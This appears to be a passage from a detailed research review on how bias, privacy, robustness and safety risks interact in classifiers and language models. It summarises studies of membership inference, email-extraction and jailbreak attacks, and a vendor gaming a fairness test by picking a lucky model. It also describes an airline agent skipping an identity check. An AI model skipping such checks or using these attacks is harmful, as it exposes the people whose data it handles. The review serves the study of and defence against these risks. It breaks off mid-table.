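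Even if the dimensions were completely independent of capability, they could still be related to one another. Coughing and fever are unrelated to a person's height, yet they often occur together because flu causes both. In the agent tests, calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, while consistency often got worse. This suggests that a company could learn something about one dimension from its score on another, though a good score on one would sometimes predict a bad score on the other. Rabanser and colleagues list such interactions as an open question, and fifteen models from three companies would be too few to settle it.

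With few runs, the scoring can also make inconsistency look like a lack of robustness. Suppose rewording has no effect on an agent, but its results vary by luck. If it passes 15 of 26 tasks with the original instructions and 13 with the reworded ones, its robustness is 13/15, or 0.87. If the two results are swapped, the ratio is above 1 and the formula caps it at 1. The average of the two scores is therefore 0.93, when it should be 1. More runs would shrink this effect.

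The study offers little evidence on whether reliability and near-term harms are separable, because it does not measure bias and covers privacy only through a few rules. One of those rules shows how reliability and privacy overlap. A caller gives an airline agent her booking reference, and the agent opens her account without checking who she is. She is the real customer, so nobody is harmed, but a stranger who guessed a reference could get the same access. Rabanser and colleagues count the skipped check as a safety violation, and it would concern a privacy auditor just as much.

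### Can a test show that bias or leakage is absent?

A model's sensitivity to wording also limits what bias and privacy tests can establish. Suppose there are twenty natural ways to ask a chatbot for a former applicant's address, and only one makes it reveal the address. A tester who picks one wording at random has a 95% chance of seeing no leak, and one who tries five different wordings still has a 75% chance. Seeing no leak in a few tries is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot will keep the address private, though a single leak would prove that it can reveal it.

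Bias tests have the same weakness. A tester could give a model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and ask it to rate them from 1 to 10. The men and women might get equal ratings, but if a recruiter instead asks "Who would fit in best here?", the model might prefer the men. Repeating the rating test a thousand times would measure the ratings very precisely, but it wouldn't show how the model answers the recruiter's question.

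Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording GAIA instructions sharply reduced several models' accuracy, while most of the leading models coped well with reworded airline tasks. They think misunderstandings do less damage in the airline tasks because agents have a narrower choice of actions. The study measured whether agents completed tasks, and an agent could fail more often without becoming more biased or leaking more information. The results are a reason to test several wordings, but they don't show how much rewording would change bias or leakage scores.

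Wording matters less if the company writes one fixed instruction and recruiters can't alter it. The tester can then use that instruction, though she still needs a realistic range of CVs and several runs. She must also repeat the test when the company changes the instruction or the model. For a chatbot that accepts any question, nobody can try every wording, so a test that finds no harm shows only that none appeared under the conditions tested.

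Bias scores for ordinary classifiers can be unstable as well. For Singh and Castillo's basic scoring models, the largest gap in false positive rates between groups averaged 30.1 percentage points on the training data but 2.5 points on people released in 2019. An auditor who had just one of these datasets would have reached a very different conclusion from an auditor who had the other.

Multiplicity also lets a developer exploit a test. Ganesh and colleagues warn that a company can search through many equally accurate models for one that meets a fairness target without being fair in any broader sense. For example, a vendor trains fifty models and submits the one with the smallest gap on the regulator's test set, a gap that is small partly by luck. Searching for a fairer model is otherwise sensible, and a test on new data can help show whether the improvement is real.

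A bias test can be hard to interpret without knowing how robust and consistent the model is, even if robust models are no less biased than fragile ones. If one office tests for bias and another for robustness, the bias office needs the robustness results to know how many prompt wordings and runs to try.

### Harm that everyone can foresee

Making a system more predictable does not necessarily make it less harmful. Suppose the company replaces its ten models with a written rule that rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. Every run gives the same answer, changes of wording or layout make no difference, and anyone who has read the rule can predict the result. If more women than men take long breaks to care for children, the rule will also consistently reject more women. The company could go on wrongly rejecting good applicants for decades.

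Foreseeable harm is easier to prove and correct, but only for people who can see how the system works. RisCanvi's statistical formula gives the same score whenever staff enter the same facts. A 2024 external audit found that its false positive rate differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. However, according to Singh and Castillo, neither inmates nor the staff who assess them can usually see such a tool's scoring rule. Under EU law, a person who claims discrimination has to produce the initial evidence, which is difficult without access to that rule.

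Having many good models to choose from can help the people affected, because it shows that accuracy does not always require a gap between groups. Among people released in 2019, RisCanvi's false positive rates differed by up to 7.5 percentage points between groups. Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk policy reduced the largest gap to 0.5 points with almost the same accuracy, and it missed 31.1% of those who reoffended, compared with 84.3% for RisCanvi. But its overall false positive rate was 27.8%, compared with 5.2% for RisCanvi. In every group, the new policy would wrongly flag a larger share of people than RisCanvi does in the group where its false positive rate is highest.

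## What happens to a classifier's other risks when one is reduced?

A repair can reduce one problem and make another worse, as Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk policy can, and the two problems can be different kinds of risk. For example, making a hiring system harder to trick may cause it to reveal more about former applicants. Duddu and colleagues surveyed these cross-effects in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "interview" and "reject". They paired seven defences with eight risks and listed 14 of the 56 pairs as unexplored.

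### Four defences

Adversarial training protects a model against inputs that somebody has altered to mislead it. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the small change that makes the model most wrong. The developer then trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

min over θ of the average, over training examples, of [ max over c of loss(x + c, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer, and *c* is any change within a chosen limit. Worst-group training has the same form, with the worst group in place of the worst change.

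Private training is the usual way to give a neural network differential privacy. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, the adjustment that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that example. Private training first clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length. It then adds them up, adds random noise, and uses the result to adjust the model. These are the same steps as for a private mean of salaries.

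Group-fairness training adds a condition about groups to the usual goal of accuracy. A common condition is equalised odds, which requires every group to have the same rates of false positives and false negatives. For a model with only yes-or-no outputs, equalised odds is the same as separation.

Outlier removal is meant to prevent poisoning, in which someone adds harmful records to the training data. It deletes records that look very different from the rest or influence the model unusually strongly, then retrains the model.

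The table lists the main effects that Duddu and colleagues report. Leakage here means the success of membership inference, an attack used to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. An asterisk marks an effect with known exceptions.

| Defence | Success of altered inputs | Leakage | Gaps in accuracy | Risks listed as unexplored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | falls (target) | rises* | rise | inferring a person's hidden attributes |
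| Private training | rises* | falls (target)* | rise | copying the model |
| Group-fairness training | rises | rises* | fall (target) | copying the model; reconstructing records |
| Outlier removal | falls | probably rises | rise | copying the model; reconstructing records; inferring facts about the whole dataset |

Eight of the nine cross-effects in the three middle columns make the other risk worse. That count may exaggerate the problem, because researchers are more likely to publish a surprising side effect than the lack of one. Also, the gaps reported for adversarial training are between categories of answers, not between groups of people.

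Removing outliers from the training data can increase leakage, because a model retrained without the most exposed records memorises others. It can also widen gaps between groups, because records of minorities may look like outliers and be deleted. Private training can make a model look robust when it isn't. It can make the model's gradients useless to attackers who rely on them to find a harmful change to an input, but other attacks still work.

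### Adversarial training and leakage

Three experiments from 2019 and 2020 show how these cross-effects arise. The models are now very old, but the measurements are unusually detailed. In the first, *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six defences against altered images. One of its datasets was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. An attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

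An ordinary network classified 95.0% of new photographs correctly but none of the altered ones. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of new photographs correctly and 46.6% of the altered ones.

Song and colleagues measured leakage by testing how well they could guess whether a photograph was in the training set. They used equal numbers of training photographs and new ones, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time. They guessed that a photograph came from the training set if the model's confidence in the right answer was above a threshold. Their best attack was right 57.4% of the time against the ordinary network and 75.7% against the adversarially trained one. They chose the threshold that worked best, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

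This is because the model was much more robust to changes in its training photographs than to changes in new ones. It correctly classified 96.1% of altered training photographs and 46.6% of altered new ones. An attacker could therefore alter a photograph and guess that it came from the training set if the model still classified it correctly, and that it didn't otherwise. These guesses would be right for 96.1% of training photographs and 53.4% of new ones, or 74.7% on average, almost as good as the researchers' best attack.

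Training against bigger changes increased the leakage. The attack was right 66.5% of the time when the limit was 2 instead of 8, and 72.4% when it was 4. Song and colleagues also removed ten training photographs at a time and retrained the models. The adversarially trained model's confidence in the removed photographs changed more than the ordinary model's, so it depended more on individual records.

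Not every defence had this effect. On photographs of clothing, three defences with a mathematical guarantee of robustness reduced the attack's accuracy from 57.1% to below 53%. But these models classified at most 90% of their training data correctly, and Song and colleagues suspected that they leaked so little because they had not learned the data well. To test this, they trained a model with one of the defences on only a fifth of CIFAR10, so that it could fit all the photographs. The attack was then 71.5% accurate without the defence and up to 78.5% accurate with it. When they made the defence stricter still, the model again fitted its data less well and leakage began to fall.

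The exception therefore supports their explanation that leakage increases when a model fits its training records more closely than new ones. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof that more training data reduces this leakage, so a developer with enough data may be able to make a model more robust while giving up less privacy.

### Private training and small groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested whether differentially private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In their clearest experiment, they trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, using only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. With ordinary training, the network classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. With private training, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s but only to 98% on 2s.

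The network trained on batches of 256 images, so a typical batch contained only two or three 8s. The network had not yet learned to classify 8s, so their gradients were large and clipping shortened them the most. In the private run, the average gradient for 8s reached a length of 170 and was still 110 at the end, far above the clipping limit of 1. The noise was about as large as what remained after clipping. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining them.

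The privacy guarantee in this experiment was also weak. Its ε of 6.23 allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 500. Duddu and colleagues report that stronger guarantees widen the gap further.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the pattern seen with the digit 8 also occurs with groups of people. They trained a network to classify gender on 29,500 photographs of people with lighter skin and 500 of people with darker skin. Private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned people. When a network classified tweets as positive or negative, private training also reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English than for those in Standard American English. This second result is harder to interpret because, to speed up training, the researchers had added emojis indicating both the right answer and the dialect to about 90% of the tweets.

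A group's size doesn't fully determine how well a private model recognises it. In a task with animal photographs, the private model recognised reptiles well even though they were fairly rare in the training data. Larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap between digits but weakened privacy, and longer training didn't help. Other researchers have since tried to change the training method itself, for example in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020).

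### Fairness training and leakage

Conversely, Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, studied how fairness affects privacy. They created 2,500 artificial records in two groups, each with positive and negative cases, and used half for training. The smallest of the four subgroups had about 25 training records. They then trained neural networks with and without a rule that made error rates almost equal across the groups.

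| Results for the smallest subgroup | Ordinary training | Fairness training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 47.8% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy on new records | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy of membership inference | 60.7% | 68.3% |

Accuracy improved much more on the training records than on new ones, because the network had memorised many of the subgroup's records. Leakage barely changed for the other three subgroups. The network also looked much fairer on the training data, where the largest gap in error rates was 0.1 percentage points, than on new data, where it was 27.5 points. An auditor who checked only the training data would have approved a model that was still unfair to new people and leaked more about the disadvantaged people in its data.

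Chang and Shokri found similar effects in real data. In records of law students, fairness training by race increased the accuracy of membership inference from 71.1% to 81.8% for the subgroup that the ordinary model served worst. The model's accuracy for new people in this subgroup rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. The subgroup consisted of students with the rarer outcome in the larger racial group, which made up 84% of the records. The people most exposed by fairness training can therefore belong to the racial majority.

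The effect on leakage also depends on the fairness method and criterion. Chang and Shokri also tried post-processing, which changes a finished model's decisions without retraining it. On the artificial data, this reduced the attack's accuracy for the smallest subgroup from 63.9% to 55%. But it achieved equality mainly by making the model worse for others. Accuracy on the training data fell from 85.6% to 48.4% for the better-served subgroup and didn't improve for the disadvantaged one. A rule that equalised only false negatives left leakage almost unchanged, because the smallest subgroup consisted of negative cases, which the rule didn't cover.

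A later study challenges the general claim that fairness training increases leakage. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models on photographs of faces, for example to recognise whether someone was smiling. The training data had nine people from one group for every one from the other, and the study compared five kinds of fairness training. Existing privacy attacks usually worked less well on the fairer models. Fairness training had reduced the models' confidence on most training photographs and removed some of the information about sensitive attributes such as gender.

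However, Tian and colleagues think this happened partly because existing attacks are weak against models with only two possible answers. They designed a much more successful attack that compares the original model's answers with the fairer model's. For example, if a company replaced a biased screening system, someone who had saved the old system's scores could compare them with the new ones, even if neither set revealed much by itself. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2023) reports the same attack, but it appears to be an earlier version of the study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

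The survey's entry for fairness training and leakage is too simple. Together, these results show that leakage may rise or fall depending on the model, the fairness method and what the attacker knows.

### Do memorisation and overfitting explain the cross-effects?

*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the results on privacy and fairness to models relying more on memorising individual records for small groups. Private training suppresses memorisation, which lowers accuracy for these groups. Fairness training pushes the model to be more accurate for them, which it may achieve by memorising more, and this increases leakage. More data from a small group should help with both problems, because the model would have less need to memorise.

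Duddu and colleagues use their conjecture about memorisation and overfitting to predict cross-effects that nobody has tested. They list factors in the data, the training and the model that influence memorisation or overfitting, such as the size of the training set. They then record whether each risk, and the effectiveness of each defence, goes up or down with each factor.

To predict how a defence against one risk will affect another, a developer finds factors that the defence changes and that affect the other risk. If the defence changes a factor in the direction that increases the risk, that factor predicts an increase, and if it changes the factor in the opposite direction, a decrease. For example, leakage increases when a model's behaviour differs more between training records and new ones. Private training reduces this difference, which correctly predicts that it reduces leakage.

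The procedure runs into trouble with adversarial training and membership inference, which share six factors:

| Shared factor | As adversarial training becomes more effective | As leakage increases | Predicted effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | goes up | goes down | less |
| Number of rare categories | goes down | goes up | less |
| Reliance on features that stay useful when data change | goes up | goes down | less |
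| Distance of training records from the point where the model's answer changes | goes up | goes down | less |
| Difference in behaviour between training records and new ones | goes up | goes up | more |
| Number of adjustable values in the model | goes up | goes up | more |

Four of the six factors predict less leakage, but Song and colleagues found more. When the factors' predictions conflict, the procedure requires an expert to decide which factor dominates, rather than following the majority. Here the expert has to choose the difference in behaviour between training records and new ones.

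Duddu and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that most attacks that extract information exploit differences in a model's behaviour, so a defence that changes those differences will strongly affect the attacks. They also say that the other, non-dominant factors stay constant when a researcher compares a model with and without a defence. This is a good reason to ignore the size of the training set, the number of rare categories and the size of the model. Adversarial training, for example, works better with more data, but it doesn't add photographs to the dataset.

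The defence is less convincing for the third factor in the table. Duddu and colleagues themselves say that adversarial training forces a model to rely on features that stay useful when data change, so this factor doesn't stay constant. The choice of the dominant factor is also close to circular. Membership inference works by detecting differences in how a model behaves on training records and new ones, and the evidence that adversarial training increases these differences comes from Song and colleagues' experiment. Someone using the procedure can therefore explain that experiment's result afterwards, but might well have predicted the opposite without already knowing it.

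Predicting new results is a fairer test of the procedure. Duddu and colleagues tried this on two unexplored pairs and were right both times. In the first, they predicted that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from a model's output. They trained models on ten facts about each person to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Fairness training increased the average reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 facts per person, it made almost no difference, which they had also predicted. However, the attack reconstructed data given to the finished model, whereas the survey defines this risk as reconstructing training records.

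In the second test, they predicted that explanations of a model's decisions would reveal facts about its training data as a whole, such as the share of women. An attacker using only the explanations could usually tell a dataset that was half women from one with a different share. These tests support the general idea, but in each, the defence and the risk shared only one of the listed factors. Neither test showed whether experts can choose the right factor when several factors lead to different predictions.

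The procedure also fails to cover two effects that link safety and privacy to bias. Adversarial training and private training each share only one factor with unequal treatment, the number of rare categories, and from this the procedure predicts that both defences will reduce inequality. In the experiments, both increased it. Duddu and colleagues exclude these pairs because rare categories of answers are not the same as small groups of people. They also say that their factors show correlations, not causes, and that there may be other causes they haven't identified. Their conjecture can help developers decide what to test, but developers still need to run the tests.

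### Combining defences

A company usually wants to reduce several risks at once, so it also needs to know whether one defence will undo another. An older rule is to combine defences that act at different stages, such as on the training data, the training itself and the finished model's answers. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) points out that this can fail. For example, a developer might hide oddly labelled images in the training data as a watermark, so that she can recognise stolen copies of her model. If a colleague then uses adversarial training, the model's response to those images may be suppressed, and the watermark would stop working.

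They identify two causes of conflict. A later defence may remove a weakness that an earlier one depends on, as adversarial training does to the watermark, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. Their method, Def\Con, predicts that a combination will work if neither happens. They compared it with the older rule on eight combinations from earlier research and 30 that they tested themselves. They scored both by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of predictions for combinations that work and for those that don't, so random guesses would score 50%.

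| | Older rule | Def\Con |
|---|---|---|
| Eight combinations from earlier research | 40% | 90% |
| 30 newly tested combinations | 36% | 86% |

The older rule did worse than guessing. Eight combinations are too few to establish much, but the 30 new ones are better evidence because the researchers had no published results for them.

Developers can also design a single training method with several goals. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan list many attempts to combine private training with fairness. However, *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* cites theoretical cases in which no differentially private model can satisfy a group-fairness rule exactly. Approximate fairness may still be possible, usually with some loss of accuracy.

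Def\Con also doesn't predict side effects on risks that neither defence targets. It counts a combination as successful if each defence still works without too much loss of accuracy. If a company combines adversarial training with fairness training, both could work as intended while the model leaks more about the people in its training data. To check for this, the company would have to try membership inference on the finished model, separately for each group.

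## Do risks in language models move independently of one another?

Two large studies of language models seem to disagree about whether risks move independently. Meng and colleagues applied defences against one risk, measured the other risks before and after, and found a statistically significant change in 77.1% of cases, which makes the risks look closely connected. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 120 finished models and found that those with good privacy scores did about as well as the rest on most other tests, so privacy looks almost independent.

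The results are compatible, because the first study tests whether one risk can be reduced without changing the others, while the second tests whether scores on different risks are correlated. Both main figures still need checking, since a statistically significant change can be tiny and a low average correlation can include a few high ones.

### Nine measures and 32 defended models

Meng and colleagues gave each model nine scores. On all of them, a higher score is worse.

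| Category | Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | How offensive the model's replies are |
| Safety | Misuse | Requests for help with illegal acts that the model doesn't refuse |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Harmless requests that it refuses |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Mistakes in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Stereotyped sentences that it agrees with |
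| Fairness | Bias query | Questions based on stereotypes that it doesn't refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Distance between its judgements about privacy and people's |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Requests for private information that it doesn't refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Real email addresses that an attacker extracts |

"Safety" here means avoiding harmful replies and needless refusals. None of the nine measures tests whether a model still works well when its inputs change, or whether people can predict its failures. The study therefore provides good evidence about how bias and privacy affect each other, but little about robustness or predictability.

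Meng and colleagues built 18 defended models by applying six defences to each of three base models. Two of the base models were Meta's Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion adjustable numbers, and the third was Google's Gemma, with 2 billion. Two of the defences target harmful replies, two target bias and two target privacy. Several are forms of unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge or habits. The researchers kept only defended models whose target risk had fallen about as much as earlier papers reported. They also checked that the models still worked, and found that scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They then added 14 defended models that other researchers had published.

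Each defended model has six measures outside the target category, which makes 192 comparisons. Meng and colleagues excluded 26 in which the score started at 0.05 or lower and changed by less than 0.05. For the other 166, they ran the original and defended models five times each, using the same prompts and random seeds for both, and applied a t-test to the five differences. They call a significant increase in risk a conflict, a significant decrease a synergy, and anything else inconclusive.

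| | Conflicts | Synergies | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 models that they built | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 models that others had published | 41 | 8 | 20 |

Conflicts therefore make up half of all comparisons. In the researchers' own experiments, harmful and helpful side effects were nearly balanced, so the finding that most significant changes are harmful depends on the 14 published models. Four of those are versions of the same Llama model with different kinds of unlearning, so the 14 are not independent of one another. None of the 32 models has more than 13 billion adjustable numbers. Commercial models can be much larger and go through many more rounds of training, so their share of conflicts could be quite different.

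### How large are the changes?

Individual results vary enormously:

| Model and defence | Measure | Before | After | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, against harmful replies | Privacy query | 0.024 | 0.312 | +0.289 | +1,222% |
| Mistral, against harmful replies | Bias agreement | 0.191 | 0.488 | +0.297 | +156% |
| Smaller Llama, against leakage | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | +0.131 | +35% |
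| Larger Llama, against bias | Privacy query | 0.462 | 0.469 | +0.007 | +1.6% |
| Alpaca, against harmful replies | Bias agreement | 0.210 | 0.145 | −0.065 | −31% |
| Gemma, against harmful replies (another method) | Bias query | 0.002 | 0.004 | +0.002 | +100% |

The first four rows all count as conflicts, although the first describes a model that started giving away private information on request and the fourth describes almost no change. A significance test can't distinguish them because it compares the size of a change with the variation between runs, and these models vary very little from run to run. For example, a privacy defence raised the larger Llama's error rate on bias recognition from 59.0% to 59.9%. By the published figures, that difference is about 15 times its uncertainty, and 2.8 times would be enough for significance. Some of the published models gave the same score in every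 run, to three decimal places, so even a trivial change would pass the test.

The t-test also covers only one source of chance, the randomness in a finished model's word sampling. It can't show whether the same defence would have the same effect if the developers retrained the model with a new seed or the testers wrote different prompts. Random word choice can't explain the overall result, since Meng and colleagues found 128 significant changes in 166 tests, and chance alone would produce about eight. But the 77.1% mainly shows that retraining a model rarely leaves its other scores exactly the same.

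Relative changes have the opposite problem when the starting value is small. The doubling in the last row of the table is consistent with a model going from one unrefused question to two out of 475, on a test of 95 questions asked five times. Meng and colleagues sensibly exclude this case from their totals. But a score that starts below 0.05 can't fall by 0.05, so their rule excludes every decrease from such a low start while keeping large increases. Increases like Gemma's jump to 0.312 belong in the study, but the rule tilts the count slightly towards conflicts.

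Side effects also depend on the model. One defence against harmful replies trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. It moved the smaller Llama's judgements about privacy further from people's, from 0.321 to 0.412, but brought the larger Llama's closer, from 0.297 to 0.271. A company therefore can't assume that a defence will have the same side effects in its own model as it had in another.

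### Bias repairs and privacy

The clearest pattern is that fairness defences increased privacy risks more often than privacy defences increased fairness risks. In the researchers' own models, fairness defences increased a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons and reduced a privacy risk in two. Privacy defences increased a fairness risk in five of 15 comparisons and reduced a fairness risk in six. If a company had separate teams for bias and privacy, the bias team might often undo some of the privacy team's work, and the privacy team would undo the bias team's work less often.

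At least two of the 14 increases should not count as significant. In one, a fairness defence raised the smaller Llama's privacy query score from 0.0500 to 0.0536, with standard deviations across runs of 0.0084 and 0.0156. With five pairs, a t-test needs a value of about 2.8 for significance, and the value here is at most 1.1, however closely the paired runs matched. Removing two increases would still leave 12 of 17, a clear majority, but these experiments used only two fairness defences, and other methods could behave differently. All three privacy scores also rose in each of the four published models that had fairness defences.

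The fairness defences often changed privacy agreement, which measures how closely a model's judgements about privacy match people's. Those judgements can diverge without the model revealing personal information, such as an address. Leakage itself rose more modestly, for example from 0.200 to 0.230 in the smaller Llama.

Testers can also miss a privacy leak if they only ask for private information directly. One published Mistral model had gone through unlearning, a defence meant to stop harmful replies. It refused every direct request for private information both before and after the defence, so its privacy query score stayed at 0. But the share of email addresses that an extraction attack recovered rose from 33.8% to 54.1%.

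### Is the defence responsible?

Any further training changes a model, so the defences might not have caused the side effects. To check this, Meng and colleagues took four of the cases where a defence had increased a risk and instead trained the original models for a similar amount on school mathematics problems. In two of the four cases, the mathematics training reduced that risk. For example, the smaller Llama's misuse score was originally 0.37, and it rose to 0.50 after a privacy defence but was 0.35 after mathematics training.

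In the other two cases, training on mathematics also increased the risk, but by less than the defence did. Gemma's misuse score rose from 0.19 to 0.30 after a fairness defence and to 0.23 after mathematics training, so ordinary training could account for about a third of the increase. Meng and colleagues report that mathematics training raised the smaller Llama's privacy agreement score by 10.1%, but the scores they list, 0.32 and 0.38, imply an increase nearer 18%, which would be about half of the defence's effect. These four cases were chosen because the risk had gone up, so they can't show how much ordinary training contributes in general, but they suggest that defences have a more specific effect than ordinary training.

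The researchers examined neurons inside the models in seven cases. A neuron is a small unit in the network whose activation, a number, helps determine the next word. For each risk, they chose a word that signals it, such as "Sure" at the start of a reply to a criminal request, and listed the neurons that most affected that word's probability. They then took the neurons on the lists for both the target risk and the affected risk, and raised and lowered each one's activation. Between 30 and 185 neurons per case were "conflict-entangled", meaning that raising the activation reduced one risk and increased the other.

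Finally, they set these neurons back to their activations in the original model and left the rest of the defended model unchanged. In the smaller Llama, the privacy defence had raised the probability of the word that signals misuse from 0.238 to 0.309. Restoring 83 neurons brought it back to 0.241, undoing 94.8% of the increase. Across the five cases where risk had increased, restoring the neurons undid between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase, whereas restoring similar but randomly chosen neurons undid almost none of it. This is much better evidence of a shared cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. However, they measured the probability of one word, which is only a rough stand-in for helping a criminal or being biased.

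Two of the seven cases concern the same pair of risks in the larger Llama, one with a fairness defence and the other with a privacy defence. Both apparently involve the same 82 neurons, but the fairness defence raised the privacy score by 0.058, while the privacy defence raised the fairness score by only 0.009. Two risks can therefore share neurons even when defending against one worsens the other much more than vice versa. How much a defence worsens the other risk depends on how much it changes those neurons.

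The researchers then tried to prevent the damage by freezing the conflict-entangled neurons. They kept these neurons' parameters at their original values and trained the rest of the model until the defence met its original goal.

| Model and defence | Affected measure | Original model | Ordinary defence | Defence with frozen neurons | Share of increase offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama, against bias | Privacy agreement | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35.0% |
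| Smaller Llama, against leakage | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63.4% |
| Larger Llama, against bias | Privacy agreement | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78.5% |
| Gemma, against bias | Privacy agreement | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196.4% |
| Larger Llama, against leakage | Bias recognition | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100.0% |

An offset above 100% means that the affected risk ended up lower than in the original model. The percentage in the last row makes the effect look larger than it is, because the initial increase was less than one percentage point. Meng and colleagues don't compare these results with freezing the same number of random neurons. They also report only one affected risk per case, so freezing might have raised other risks. Still, the method reduced a side effect while keeping the defence, so how far two risks can be separated may depend on small changes to the defence.

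### Comparing finished models

Deniz and colleagues instead compared 121 models without modifying them. They gave each model the same 46 English-language tests, grouped into nine areas, and scored each area from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. Unlike Meng and colleagues, they measured robustness directly. One area covers reworded prompts meant to mislead a model, another covers unfamiliar styles such as Shakespearean English, and a third covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

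They then calculated how strongly the scores correlate across models. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in an exact straight line, −1 means that one falls in an exact straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. The last three rows below are calculated from the 42 models for which they list every score individually.

| Pair of scores | Correlation |
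|---|---|
| Robustness to misleading prompts and to unfamiliar styles | 0.75 |
| Privacy and refusal of harmful requests | 0.38 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to answer harmless questions | −0.39 |
| Fairness and robustness to misleading prompts | about 0.42 |
| Privacy and robustness to misleading prompts | about −0.31 |
| Fairness and privacy | about −0.03 |

Privacy's eight correlations had an average absolute value of 0.13, and six were not significant. Deniz and colleagues therefore call privacy nearly independent of the other areas. Its moderate correlation with refusing harmful requests is an exception that the average makes easy to overlook. That link is understandable, since a request for somebody's bank details is a harmful request.

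The study's evidence for a conflict between safety and usefulness is the correlation of −0.39, which means that models that resist jailbreaks tend to refuse more harmless questions. But it accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models, and some do well at both. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude 3.5 on both resisting jailbreaks (90.2 against 70.5) and answering harmless questions (87.9 against 67.2), so a developer can evidently improve one without giving up the other.

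Fairer models also tend to be more robust to misleading prompts, which fits the earlier finding that the same fault can cause both bias and fragility. A simpler explanation is that fairness and robustness both depend on general ability. The smallest models did badly at both, and a model has to understand a question well to avoid falling back on a stereotype or being misled by a reworded sentence. We can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

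These figures are also less certain than they would be with the same number of unrelated models, because many of the models are closely related. Five of the Qwen 3.5 models scored about 99 for resisting jailbreaks and between 48 and 54 for privacy. They probably share most of their training methods, so their results are closer to one observation than to five independent ones.

The data also include something close to an experiment in distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another. When developers distilled the DeepSeek-R1 model into a Llama model, its robustness to misleading prompts fell from 56.9 to 2.6, while its fairness fell only from 65.7 to 59.3 and its privacy from 78.6 to 73.5. Models that score higher on fairness usually score higher on robustness too, but here robustness fell much further than fairness.

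Deniz and colleagues think the distilled model became overconfident by copying its teacher word for word, so that small changes to a prompt could flip its answers. But the test questions have two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score far above 2.6. The model may instead have given no usable answer to most questions, perhaps because models of this kind write out long chains of reasoning and the test cut every reply off at 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words).

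### Did newer models become worse at privacy?

Deniz and colleagues also compared successive generations in seven families of models. Privacy scores fell in six, although Gemini's fell by only 0.2 points. The biggest drop was from GPT-4o to GPT-5, where the privacy score fell by 21.7 points while the overall score rose by 3.8. They conclude that privacy often gets worse as models become more capable, though not inevitably, since Grok's score rose slightly.

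Nearly all of GPT-5's drop comes from one of the four privacy tests, which asks for the email addresses of people in an archive of messages from the energy company Enron. GPT-4o withheld or failed to produce 99.5% of the addresses, while GPT-5 did so for only 11.5%. On the other three tests, the two models were within two points of each other. When the tester first showed some names with their addresses, the figures were 93% and 8.5%, but a model that sees such examples may work out the company's usual pattern and guess the next address. The test would count a correct guess as leakage even if the model had memorised nothing.

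The comparison also mixed models of different sizes. The model listed as GPT-5 was the smaller GPT-5 mini, while GPT-4o was the full model. The second-biggest drop, 13.5 points for Llama, was between a model with 3 billion parameters and a much larger one with a different design. The remaining changes range from a fall of 6.8 points to a rise of 1.0. In the following generation, Gemini rose from 58.9 to 65.1 and the largest Gemma from 68.2 to 69.6. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the results are a reason to retest privacy with each new version, but they aren't good evidence of a steady decline.

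### How a zero correlation can hide a side effect

Meng and colleagues found that fairness defences usually increased privacy risks, yet fairness and privacy are almost uncorrelated across the models that Deniz and colleagues list. To see how both can be true, suppose four companies, A to D, each sell a chatbot, and a tester scores each chatbot for leakage and bias from 0 to 100, with higher scores worse. Only C and D have added a privacy defence.

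| Company | Leakage and bias before any defence | Leakage and bias in the finished product |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 and 30 | 40 and 30 |
| B | 40 and 50 | 40 and 50 |
| C | 40 and 10 | 20 and 30 |
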